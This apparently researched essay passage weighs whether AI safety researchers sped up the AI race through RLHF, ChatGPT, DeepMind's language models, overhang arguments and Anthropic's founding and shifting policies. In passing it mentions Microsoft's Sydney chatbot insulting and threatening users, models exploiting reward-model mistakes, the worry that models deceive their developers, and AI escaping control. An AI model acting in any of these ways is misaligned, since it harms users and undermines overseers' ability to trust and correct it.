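ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. Schulman's team built it, and a researcher who was on the team around that time described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback, but dropped the unreliable browsing. Ngo doesn't remember anyone making much of a safety case for the launch, and supposes that the team thought somebody else would release a chatbot if they didn't. Two months later, analysts reported that no consumer product had ever gained users so fast. ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into AI and led Microsoft and Google to compete publicly.

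### Irving at DeepMind

When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, hardly anyone there was interested in language models. Hassabis and other senior scientists thought an intelligent system would need some experience of a real or simulated world, which words alone would not provide. Legg had recently founded a safety team and a secretive AGI team, which some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team". For a while the AGI team was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where simulated creatures would hunt and eat each other and perhaps evolve intelligence, but nothing seems to have come of it.

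Irving changed this after he arrived from OpenAI in 2019. In Mallaby's account, Irving's arrival "tipped the balance" because he could speak with authority about what a rival was doing. He knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to do better. He also answered Hassabis by arguing that people have experience of the world and have written a great deal of it down.

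In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others then took over the scaling, while Irving led Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with human feedback and announced in September 2022. Researchers at DeepMind, like those at OpenAI, said that good safety research needed larger models. Some also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's usual approach of training agents by reinforcement learning in games and simulations.

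Ngo doubts that this second argument was sincere. He asks why researchers went on to apply reinforcement learning to language models if they feared it. That is a fair question, but a model that learns mostly from human writing and then gets a little reinforcement learning may still be safer than an agent that learns everything by trial and error. Sam Marks, who leads scalable oversight research at Anthropic, commented under Ngo's essay that he thinks language models are safer than what companies might have built instead.

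DeepMind never released Sparrow as a product, but Ngo considers it important for Gemini, Google's current public chatbot. Hassabis had expected Sparrow to fail because reinforcement learning "seemed too easy". He later concluded that the raw networks weren't compelling to talk to and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

DeepMind would surely have noticed GPT-3 in 2020 without Irving's help, and other teams at Google were already building language models, so he may have saved it months rather than years. But he was a safety researcher, and he took the approach from one leading laboratory to its main rival.

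Irving later left for the British government's AI Security Institute. Explaining the move, he wrote that safety work inside the companies both makes AI safer and speeds it up. He still believed that the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but had found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". This is the closest that any of the people Ngo criticises most for this work has come to publicly expressing regret. None of Christiano, Irving, Leike, Schulman and Amodei appears to have replied under Ngo's essay.

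### Days, weeks or months

Christiano had defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that most fields progress by solving one real problem at a time, and that few people will listen to a researcher who says RLHF might fail in some exotic way if nobody has tried it yet. He also thought that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that the safety community took many weak arguments too seriously.

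He thought the harm was small. RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, he argued, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He also disliked the idea of delaying AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and the public would oppose new ones.

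In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not in the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period. A third of a per cent of three years is between three and four days, which fits his other guess that he cut "a few days" from the time until powerful AI. Greenblatt's guess of six months to three years covered everything done by all the effective altruists who took jobs at OpenAI, so the two guesses don't strictly conflict, but it would take many people with as much effect as Christiano to account for the difference.

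Habryka was "very confused" that anyone could call RLHF unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. He wrote that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He had overlooked Sparrow, but Irving led that project, so it supports Habryka's point that everyone using the method seemed to have got it from the same small group.

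Christiano replied that Schulman, an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Habryka didn't find Schulman a convincing example, because Schulman cared about safety too. Habryka thought Schulman might not have worked on RLHF if Christiano had told him forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

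Habryka and Christiano disagreed less when they estimated how much sooner the money would bring AGI. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that, and thought it might bring AGI forward by a week or two. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most investment in AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

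Both were guessing very early in the boom. Even so, one of the community's harshest critics was talking about only a few months when discussing the most famous product of its research. Habryka was less worried about the time than about Microsoft and Google both being committed to the race. He expected this to make regulation much harder, and he considered the two companies much less careful than the laboratories that had been leading until then.

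In a concession his critics seldom quote, Christiano also said he thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training language models, "not the RLHF stuff". That view moves much of the responsibility from his own project to the scaling that Amodei and Irving supported.

### Would supervised training have been enough?

Christiano's defence depends heavily on his claim that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He thought people were excited because ChatGPT was free, easy to use and aimed at the public rather than software developers, and because few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

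Ngo answers with the InstructGPT result but misreports it. He quotes OpenAI's statement that the small model beat the one with 175 billion parameters, and adds in brackets that the larger model had received supervised training. The larger model was plain GPT-3, which had received none. The result therefore shows that the whole three-step process works very well, but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from the imitation that came before it.

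Ouyang and colleagues report a more relevant comparison, in which InstructGPT beat their supervised baseline about 73% of the time, a clear advantage but far smaller than the one Ngo had in mind. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, suggested to him that the original result might be inflated because the model had been trained on the preferences of the people judging it. Ouyang's team had checked for this in a small experiment, in which raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

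Two similar models that OpenAI sold in 2022 allowed a more direct comparison. Text-davinci-002 had supervised training, and text-davinci-003 had RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests and called the difference real but modest. One reader disagreed. They had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better from the first day. Another pointed out that OpenAI might also have improved the later model in other ways, in which case the comparison can't show much about the effect of RLHF.

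The supervised model also used human feedback. OpenAI seems to have had reviewers rate the model's answers and then trained it to imitate the highest-rated ones, which some researchers would call a simple kind of reinforcement learning. So even if Christiano is right that ChatGPT didn't need the third step, it probably needed human ratings, which were a large part of what his team had worked out how to use.

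In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, which called itself Sydney and was soon insulting and threatening users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that a company using the next best method to RLHF would end up with something it couldn't sell, and Ngo later used the same example. But a commenter noted that Sydney also repeated itself a lot, which older models without RLHF did not do. That suggests Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Habryka accepted that poor data might be to blame, but was sceptical enough to suggest a bet.

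Another commenter suggested what may be the best answer, that supervised training and RLHF might produce good answers about equally often, while RLHF is much better at preventing terrible ones. The difference would hardly matter to someone who asks a chatbot for five drafts and picks the best, but it would matter a great deal to a large company that fears bad headlines. If this is right, OpenAI could have launched an exciting chatbot in 2022 with supervised training alone, but would have had more trouble keeping it respectable, and Google and Microsoft might have been slower to offer one to a billion people. Hassabis's remark fits this view but doesn't prove it, because he was comparing Sparrow with raw networks.

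### Whether the first step led to a second

RLHF was supposed to prepare the way for debate and the other forms of scalable oversight. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came." He knows of only two attempts at more principled work at OpenAI, and neither went very far. He also notes that Christiano's theory relied on systems that imitate people being safe, yet the team's papers all added reinforcement learning because it performed better. He sees little difference between this research and what a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done.

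Christiano has admitted part of this. He expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger than he expected. He called this the strongest argument that his work achieved little. The safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent those years on ideas that can be tested on small models.

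Marks defended starting with RLHF, the simpler method. Suppose a team skips RLHF, builds a debate system and finds it gives good answers. The debate may have helped, or the system may just have benefited from the human ratings that went into it. Without an RLHF system to compare it with, the team can't tell. Marks said he had nodded along to Ngo's list of Christiano's choices, thinking he would have made the same ones. He agreed that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced they had.

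A commenter reminded Ngo that even Yudkowsky had praised one of the OpenAI team's papers at the time, a 2020 follow-up on training models to summarise text. Yudkowsky credited the researchers with realising that a model would start to exploit the reward model's mistakes if they trained it too hard, and with measuring how soon this happened. Ngo called the praise surprising and useful evidence, and it moved him a little towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

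If the community's leading pessimist saw value in the research in 2020, it is significantly harder to say that Christiano should have known better. But praising a careful measurement does not imply approval of the whole programme, and nobody had yet turned the research into a product.

### The overhang argument

The researchers also argued that, even if their work did speed AI up, it was safer to use up any "overhang" early and let AI improve gradually. An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that someone could later exploit to improve AI suddenly.

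Suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year, and a model becomes dangerous when a company trains it on a million of them. If companies always use every chip they can get, they will train a model on half a million chips a year before they train the dangerous one, and researchers will have that year to study a nearly dangerous model. But if companies train on only 10,000 chips while the supply keeps growing, they could go from 10,000 to a million as soon as somebody shows that large models are profitable.

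Christiano made two versions of this case. In his defence of RLHF, he argued that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with "faster and more abrupt change later" when they found out. He thought most useful safety work would happen once systems were close to being dangerous, so time at that stage is worth more than time now. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argued for publishing what language models can do as agents, even though this might attract investment. He wrote that if such agents are weak only because few people have tried to improve them, they are "dry tinder", meaning they could improve quickly once more people try.

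Ngo's first objection is the common-sense one that starting earlier usually means getting further, so anyone who claims the opposite needs to name something that will hold progress back later. People in the community made overhang arguments for speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would limit progress, but nothing will if they succeed in speeding up everything.

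The usual candidate was the supply of chips, which is hard to increase quickly. Altman used this argument too, and Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the danger from a stock of unused computing power. Ngo stopped believing him after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, since someone worried about a surplus of chips would not try to build more.

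His more technical objection concerns a software-driven takeoff, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress explodes without any new chips. Ngo doesn't expect this himself, but he says that Greenblatt, the researcher Tom Davidson and Christiano all take it seriously. If they are right, the supply of chips won't limit progress at the critical moment, and everyone who sped up software to avoid a hardware overhang brought the takeoff closer. Marks disagreed with much of the essay but thought this was a good point and that the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

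One commenter replied that nobody had denied that working faster would bring the takeoff sooner. The claim was that the takeoff would then be slower, giving people more time between its beginning and its end. The commenter argued that this still holds if software drives the takeoff, because an AI system improving itself in a world with fewer chips can run fewer experiments at once. Someone can therefore consistently believe in both an overhang and a software-driven takeoff.

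But the reply works only if the earlier takeoff happens with fewer chips. Another commenter expected it to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending, which would be almost the worst possible time. The first commenter had already conceded that impressive products might lead companies to buy more chips, and ChatGPT did. The overhang argument is therefore weakest for ChatGPT, the product that grew most directly out of the safety researchers' work.

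## Anthropic: its founders, its funders and its move to the frontier

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 to start a rival company, Anthropic, saying they would put safety first. Members of the AI safety community supplied much of the early money and most of the early staff. Amodei had been running the company for almost two years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, several prominent members of the AI safety community signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company".

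The AI safety community was more closely involved with Anthropic than with DeepMind or OpenAI. Two of the company's founders, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, had given some of the community's warnings themselves when they helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The debate is about whether a company run by people worried about AI makes the race safer or just adds another competitor.

### Why the founders left OpenAI

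In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, former employees told Nolan (2026) that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Altman had fallen out personally.

According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei and others complained to OpenAI's directors that Altman had already decided on the Microsoft deal and the commercial release of GPT-3 while letting people who disagreed think they still had a say. Amodei then suggested leaving to Jared Kaplan, a friend from graduate school who had led the work on scaling laws. Those laws implied that each new generation of models would need far more computing power, so the cost of starting a competitor would keep rising. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that they were "on a clock". Hao thinks the founders' concern about safety was real,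 but that Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed.

Anthropic argued in "Core Views on AI Safety", a statement from March 2023, that its researchers needed powerful models to study the problems of such models. Amodei has long made a second argument, which he calls the "race to the top". If one company accepts costly safety measures and still sells a good product, its rivals lose their excuse for doing less, and staff, customers and lawmakers start to expect the same from them.

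Both arguments require Anthropic to be good at building AI. A company with weak models would have little to study, and its rivals could ignore it. This form of inside influence is much more demanding than Tallinn's small stake in DeepMind or Karnofsky's vote on OpenAI's board. Amodei had already tried to persuade OpenAI from a senior job there, and decided he needed a company of his own.

### Who paid for it

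Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, "to build more reliable, general AI systems", according to the announcement listed in *‘Anthropic’ directory*, Gwern Branwen's collection of links about the company. Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Remmelt Ellen writes that Moskovitz did so on the advice of Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded the company.

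FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, invested in Anthropic's second round, about a year after the first, paying $500 million for non-voting shares. It went bankrupt that November, and in 2024 its administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. Critics often mistakenly list Bankman-Fried among the first investors, as Ellen did until Tallinn corrected him.

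The mistake matters because the argument that effective altruists' money sped up the race is stronger for FTX than for first-round investors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz. Those two had worried about AI for years, and the founders presumably wanted investors like them. FTX put in four times as much as the whole first round, but it had no vote it could use to make Anthropic more careful. It also invested before ChatGPT, when very few people would have put half a billion dollars into a company with no product.

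Tallinn says he made little difference to how much Anthropic raised. In his reply to Ellen, he wrote that the founders would certainly have found the same amount elsewhere, perhaps at a better price, and that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start. As he understood it, the founders didn't want investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He conceded that having "aligned" investors might have helped with recruitment. Ellen accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

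### The invitation Wei Dai declined

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and one of LessWrong's most respected contributors on decision theory, says he turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's first funding round. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. His view of Amodei came partly from a private document called "The Big Blob of Compute", in which Amodei argued that AI would keep improving as developers gave it more computing power.

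The company had invited a number of rationalists and effective altruists to invest, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He considered a kinder explanation, that it wanted people worried about AI risk to hold it to account. But the investors' money was to go through a separate fund whose manager would cast all their votes, and Dai did not know the manager as someone very concerned about AI risk. Although start-ups often use such funds, the funds can let investors cast their own votes, and Anthropic hadn't chosen that option.

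The round valued Anthropic at $1 billion. The company was worth 1,500 times as much at its public sale, although later share issues diluted the early stakes. Dai says he doesn't regret refusing. He doubts he could have used the profits to make up for the investment, because he finds it hard to identify causes he is confident would do more good than harm.

One reader told him that he could have invested in Anthropic and still criticised it in public, since his money was too small to matter. Another disagreed, arguing that early investors matter much more than later ones and that most of Anthropic's first employees joined because safety people seemed to endorse it. An investor who attacks a company may also be shut out of its next funding round, and he would lose a fortune if he persuaded lawmakers to restrict it.

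Tallinn had heard similar criticism and called it "a fair criticism from the FDT perspective". FDT is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed at MIRI. Someone following it chooses as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way, whereas the usual advice is to consider what your own choice will cause.

Suppose a new AI company wants to raise $100 million. Twenty investors who worry about AI are each considering putting in $5 million, and a careless venture capital firm will replace any one of them who drops out. Each investor sees that refusing would change nothing, so each decides to invest and give the profits to safety research. Because all 20 reason the same way, they supply the entire round and lend the company their good reputations. Under functional decision theory, each would instead compare a world in which all 20 invest with one in which all 20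 refuse. If they all refuse, the company has to raise the whole $100 million from careless firms and has no trusted backers to show to recruits, so it might start later or not at all.

Tallinn agreed that critics were right to judge his general policy, which is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe, instead of judging each investment alone, but he still defended the policy. He thought that if investors worried about AI all stayed away, the companies would find other money and the profits would go to people who wouldn't spend them on safety. He also expected his donations to be most useful if AI advanced quickly, which is when his shares would be worth most.

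Dai declined to use functional decision theory to support his position. He suspects that people differ so much in their values and attitudes to risk that hardly anyone's choice is tied to anyone else's. He had relied instead on ordinary ethics and on the worry that owning shares would bias him. Another commenter pointed out that an investor who refuses to invest because of the theory can influence only others who follow it, and most venture capitalists don't.

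The objection about endorsement relies only on ordinary cause and effect. If a recruit joins Anthropic because Tallinn backed it, then his investment helped cause that. Tallinn said this worry had given him pause, and that he had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky around the time he invested. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. His plan also depends on selling the shares, and he admitted in 2025 that he had trouble turning them into money for donations. The public sale should eventually make that easier.

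### Ellen's and Ngo's charges

Ellen's 2025 post is the longest attack on Anthropic from within the community. He argued that its leading researchers had acted "in effect as moderate accelerationists" since their days at OpenAI, where several of them scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that they then founded a company that competed on capabilities. In his account, Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind, and the Amodeis founded Anthropic because they distrusted Altman. Each time, people worried about AI joined or funded the new company, which then came to depend on a technology giant for computing power. Anthropic relied on Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in it by the end of 2024.

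He also accused the company of weakening regulation. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic opposed the original version and asked legislators to let the state punish companies only after serious harm occurred. It gave lukewarm support to an amended bill, which the governor vetoed. Later that year Anthropic began supplying its models to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor.

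Ellen warned readers that his analysis wasn't balanced. He left out the details of Anthropic's safety research because he thought none of it was important enough to justify the speed-up. That's a large omission, since the research is half of the company's case for existing. His examples of Anthropic pushing capabilities forward are also fairly weak. In 2023 it offered a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT, and in 2024 it released an early agent that could operate a computer. Ellen didn't count either as a major advance, and he agreed that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI with its releases. Most of the acceleration he blames on Anthropic's founders happened before they left OpenAI.

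In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo also criticises this history. He thinks Amodei's early racing on behalf of OpenAI did much to create the problem that Amodei "now purports to be solving by racing on behalf of Anthropic", and he calls this a blind spot in Anthropic's public discussions. Amodei could fairly answer that someone who helped cause a problem may still be the right person to fix it, but people are entitled to ask what he would do differently, especially as his solution again involves building the most capable models he can.

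Ngo's more original charge concerns Anthropic's first paper, "A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment", published in December 2021. The researchers wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. They gave language models a long prompt containing sample conversations with such an assistant, and compared ways of training models to behave like it. They argued that alignment researchers used to have an excuse for working on theory or narrow systems, because there was no general-purpose AI to study. Now that large language models existed, they thought it was time to "tackle alignment directly".

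Ngo finds this close to absurd. In his view, the researchers were inventing an assistant so that they would have something to align, rather than making an existing one better behaved, and it became the predecessor of Claude, the company's main product. His description is fair, since "helpful" was one of the three goals and a more helpful assistant is more valuable. But the paper by itself probably did little to speed up the race. OpenAI published InstructGPT three months later, after years of work towards it.

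Ngo is harsher about what followed. Anthropic soon replaced much of the human feedback in its training with feedback from AI systems, then used models to write tests for other models. He suspects that it now relies on AI so widely that it can't tell whether its models are deceiving it. He also expects its attempt to automate alignment research to speed up AI self-improvement, because a model that can do alignment research can do capabilities research too.

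### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Many people in the community believed that Anthropic had promised to stay slightly behind the best public models. They felt betrayed in March 2024, when the company announced that its new Claude 3 models set "new industry benchmarks" and that the largest outperformed its peers on most of the common tests.

Nobody has produced a public document containing the promise. "Core Views" came closest, saying that Anthropic generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only once the gap with other public models had narrowed. The company did not commit to never going first, though a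 reader could easily take this for such a policy.

The rest of the evidence is testimony about private conversations. Moskovitz understood from Amodei that Anthropic had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier" when launching models. Gwern Branwen recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but release only second-best ones, catching up only after somebody else had moved ahead, so that it could stay relevant without driving the race.

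Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, remembered the strategy differently. When he was deciding whether to join, he understood it as thinking carefully about when to release models, and never got the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. He added that the strategy had become more definite by 2024, because Anthropic had a written safety policy setting conditions for building and releasing stronger models. That policy did not require Anthropic to stay behind other developers. Gwern concluded that he should have read the policy more carefully.

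Anthropic's defenders suggested that an intention had turned into a promise as people repeated it, and one argued that Claude 3 hadn't meaningfully advanced the frontier anyway. Others found it hard to believe that two people as different as Moskovitz and Gwern had both misheard. Gwern's account is more useful than Moskovitz's because it has a date and describes a detailed policy. It also fits what Anthropic did, since the company's first two public Claude models were weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

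Amodei was therefore probably describing a real policy in 2022, which some listeners took as a commitment. The policy seems to have changed soon after ChatGPT came out. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch it had obtained, in which Anthropic told investors that it wanted a billion dollars to build a model ten times more capable than any then in existence, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch. Circumstances had changed, and a company may change its plans. But Anthropic had good reason to tell its staff and supporters plainly that it had dropped the old plan, because they had chosen the company partly on the strength of it.

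Amodei now leaves little doubt that he wants Anthropic at the frontier. In October 2026 he wrote that a company can do far more to drive a race to the top if it is "at the frontier". He was replying to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, who had complained, among other things, about Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the whole reply. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, but his own argument makes much the same point as the remark.

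### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint, which even Ngo praises, was holding Claude back. It had a working chatbot months before ChatGPT came out, and could perhaps have had the public success that went to OpenAI. But holding Claude back didn't prevent the rush that followed, and Anthropic may have helped to bring it on a little sooner simply by being a credible rival. Hao has reported that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

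Anthropic's research is a stronger point in its favour. Olah's team studies which parts of a model represent which ideas, and Ngo calls its early work "very cool". He also praises a paper on whether language models can tell what they know as a real scientific finding. Ellen replies that progress has stalled with only small pieces of networks understood, and that the research made Anthropic's larger models seem safer than they were. But Anthropic published the work, so anyone can use it, including its critics. Olah had already begun his research at Google and OpenAI, and it is hard to say how much of it he and his colleagues would have done elsewhere.

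The race to the top has had at least one clear success. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Hubinger had in mind. It set out levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company would need at each level. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and deploying it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted policies of their own. Anthropic's lobbying contributed to this, as did the British government's request that leading companies describe such policies before its AI summit that November.

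Paul Christiano, who had recently become a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, argued that even early policies like this one reduced risk because they made a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind. He didn't think they could replace regulation, and he wrote that a lasting, well-enforced worldwide pause would reduce risk further.

Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans. He said the company had argued for a stronger version when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. Other sacrifices he listed included strict filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, delaying the release of a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the US Department of War. He thought these far outweighed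 the decisions Calvin had criticised.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that these decisions did the company a lot of harm, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. He also criticises a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, which leaked that autumn. It would have overridden so many state laws that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Overall, he thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

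Defenders can also point out that people take warnings more seriously from a leading company than from a small one. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and within days the US government ordered it to restrict the model. The same month the company called for the world to have the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. That request is harder to dismiss as the complaint of a company that has fallen behind, because Anthropic is at the front of the race, but critics would like Anthropic itself to slow down.

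### The pause commitment goes

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Kaplan, by then its chief science officer, said that a halt "wouldn't actually help anyone". He didn't think it made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic similarly wrote that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

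*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical LessWrong review of the new policy, describes what replaced the promise. Anthropic will keep pace with competitors even if that means releasing a model that might be unsafe. If competitors have strong safeguards, it plans to at least match them. It commits to waiting until its own safeguards are good enough, but only if it is in the lead. Nothing in the policy automatically blocks a release.

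The change worried people because it removed the most important part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's defenders had pointed to that policy as the real constraint on the company two years earlier, when Claude 3 made it clear that Anthropic would not stay behind the frontier.

Not every critic wanted Anthropic to keep the promise. A companion post, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, includes the view that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic should never have published it. On this view, Anthropic was right to drop the policy but should still be held responsible for breaking its word. A company that stopped because of a careless promise would look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back. It would do better to stop because stopping was right, and then campaign for a general pause.

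That seems a sensible position, but it undermines the race to the top. The original policy was impressive because it bound Anthropic whatever its rivals did. A promise that holds only while Anthropic leads gives a company in second place no reason to slow down. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which in turn gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. By July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described a retreat across the industry. If Anthropic takes credit for rivals copying its policy in 2023, it should also accept some responsibility for their behaviour in 2026.

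Amodei has defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility, and he still says that Anthropic is holding back. In an interview on the day of the public sale, quoted in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026), he compared the recent speed-up in AI to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour and can now go at 200. He said Anthropic had chosen to drive at only 90 and was using the rest of the surplus to build its models "in the right way". Outsiders can't check these figures, but by his own comparison the company is moving 50% faster than before.

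### "Not a safe AI company"

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters.

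The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* against the company the day before. The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. It also said the company used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) complained of a gap between the company's branding and its conduct. The statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026).

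The number is impressive but doesn't measure opinion in the AI safety community. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker; Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's xAI; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Some of them presumably dislike Anthropic's warnings more than its part in the AI race.

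The insiders' signatures are more informative. Soares, MIRI's president, signed five years after Tallinn consulted him about investing. So did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and shared his belief in larger language models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could believe this without thinking it the most careless company, because the company most likely to build a dangerous machine first is also the one best placed to cause the disaster, however sincere its staff.

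Anthropic answered the criticism with its old case. A spokesperson told Nolan that it had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Amodei, speaking at the stock exchange, said there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI would go with little attention to safety and how it would go if companies were obsessed with it. Amodei and his critics are partly addressing different questions. He compares Anthropic with what other companies would do in its place, and by that standard it has a respectable record. The signatories ask whether anyone should be racing to build self-improving AI at all, a question that Anthropic can't answer by being more careful than OpenAI.

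## Whether the race would have happened anyway

Amodei defends Anthropic by comparing it with the company that would otherwise have stood in its place. People who took part in the other episodes defend themselves in much the same way. Somebody else would have backed DeepMind, challenged Google, paid OpenAI's bills or trained a chatbot on human ratings. Whether that excuses anyone depends on who the somebody was and how far behind they were. A rough judgement for each episode looks like this:

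| Episode | Likeliest alternative | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing DeepMind to Thiel, 2010 | Another investor, or an AGI team inside a big technology company | A year or two |
| Founding OpenAI, 2015 | Google and DeepMind carry on without an independent rival | A rival might have taken several years |
| Open Philanthropy's grant, 2017 | Other donors, or an earlier turn to investors | Months |
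| Human feedback and larger models, 2017 to 2022 | Schulman or Google | Months for the feedback, perhaps a year or more for the models |
| Founding Anthropic, 2021 | Venture capitalists supply the money, or the founders stay at OpenAI | The money at once, but the founders had no obvious replacements |

Money was the easiest thing to replace, which is why Tallinn could hope to displace careless investors. People who believed in AGI early and had senior jobs at companies able to act on that belief were much harder to replace, and Amodei was one of them at OpenAI in 2019. So the Open Philanthropy grant, which people have argued about for years, probably changed less than Amodei's insistence on using all of Microsoft's chips for GPT-3.

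### Why it might have come anyway

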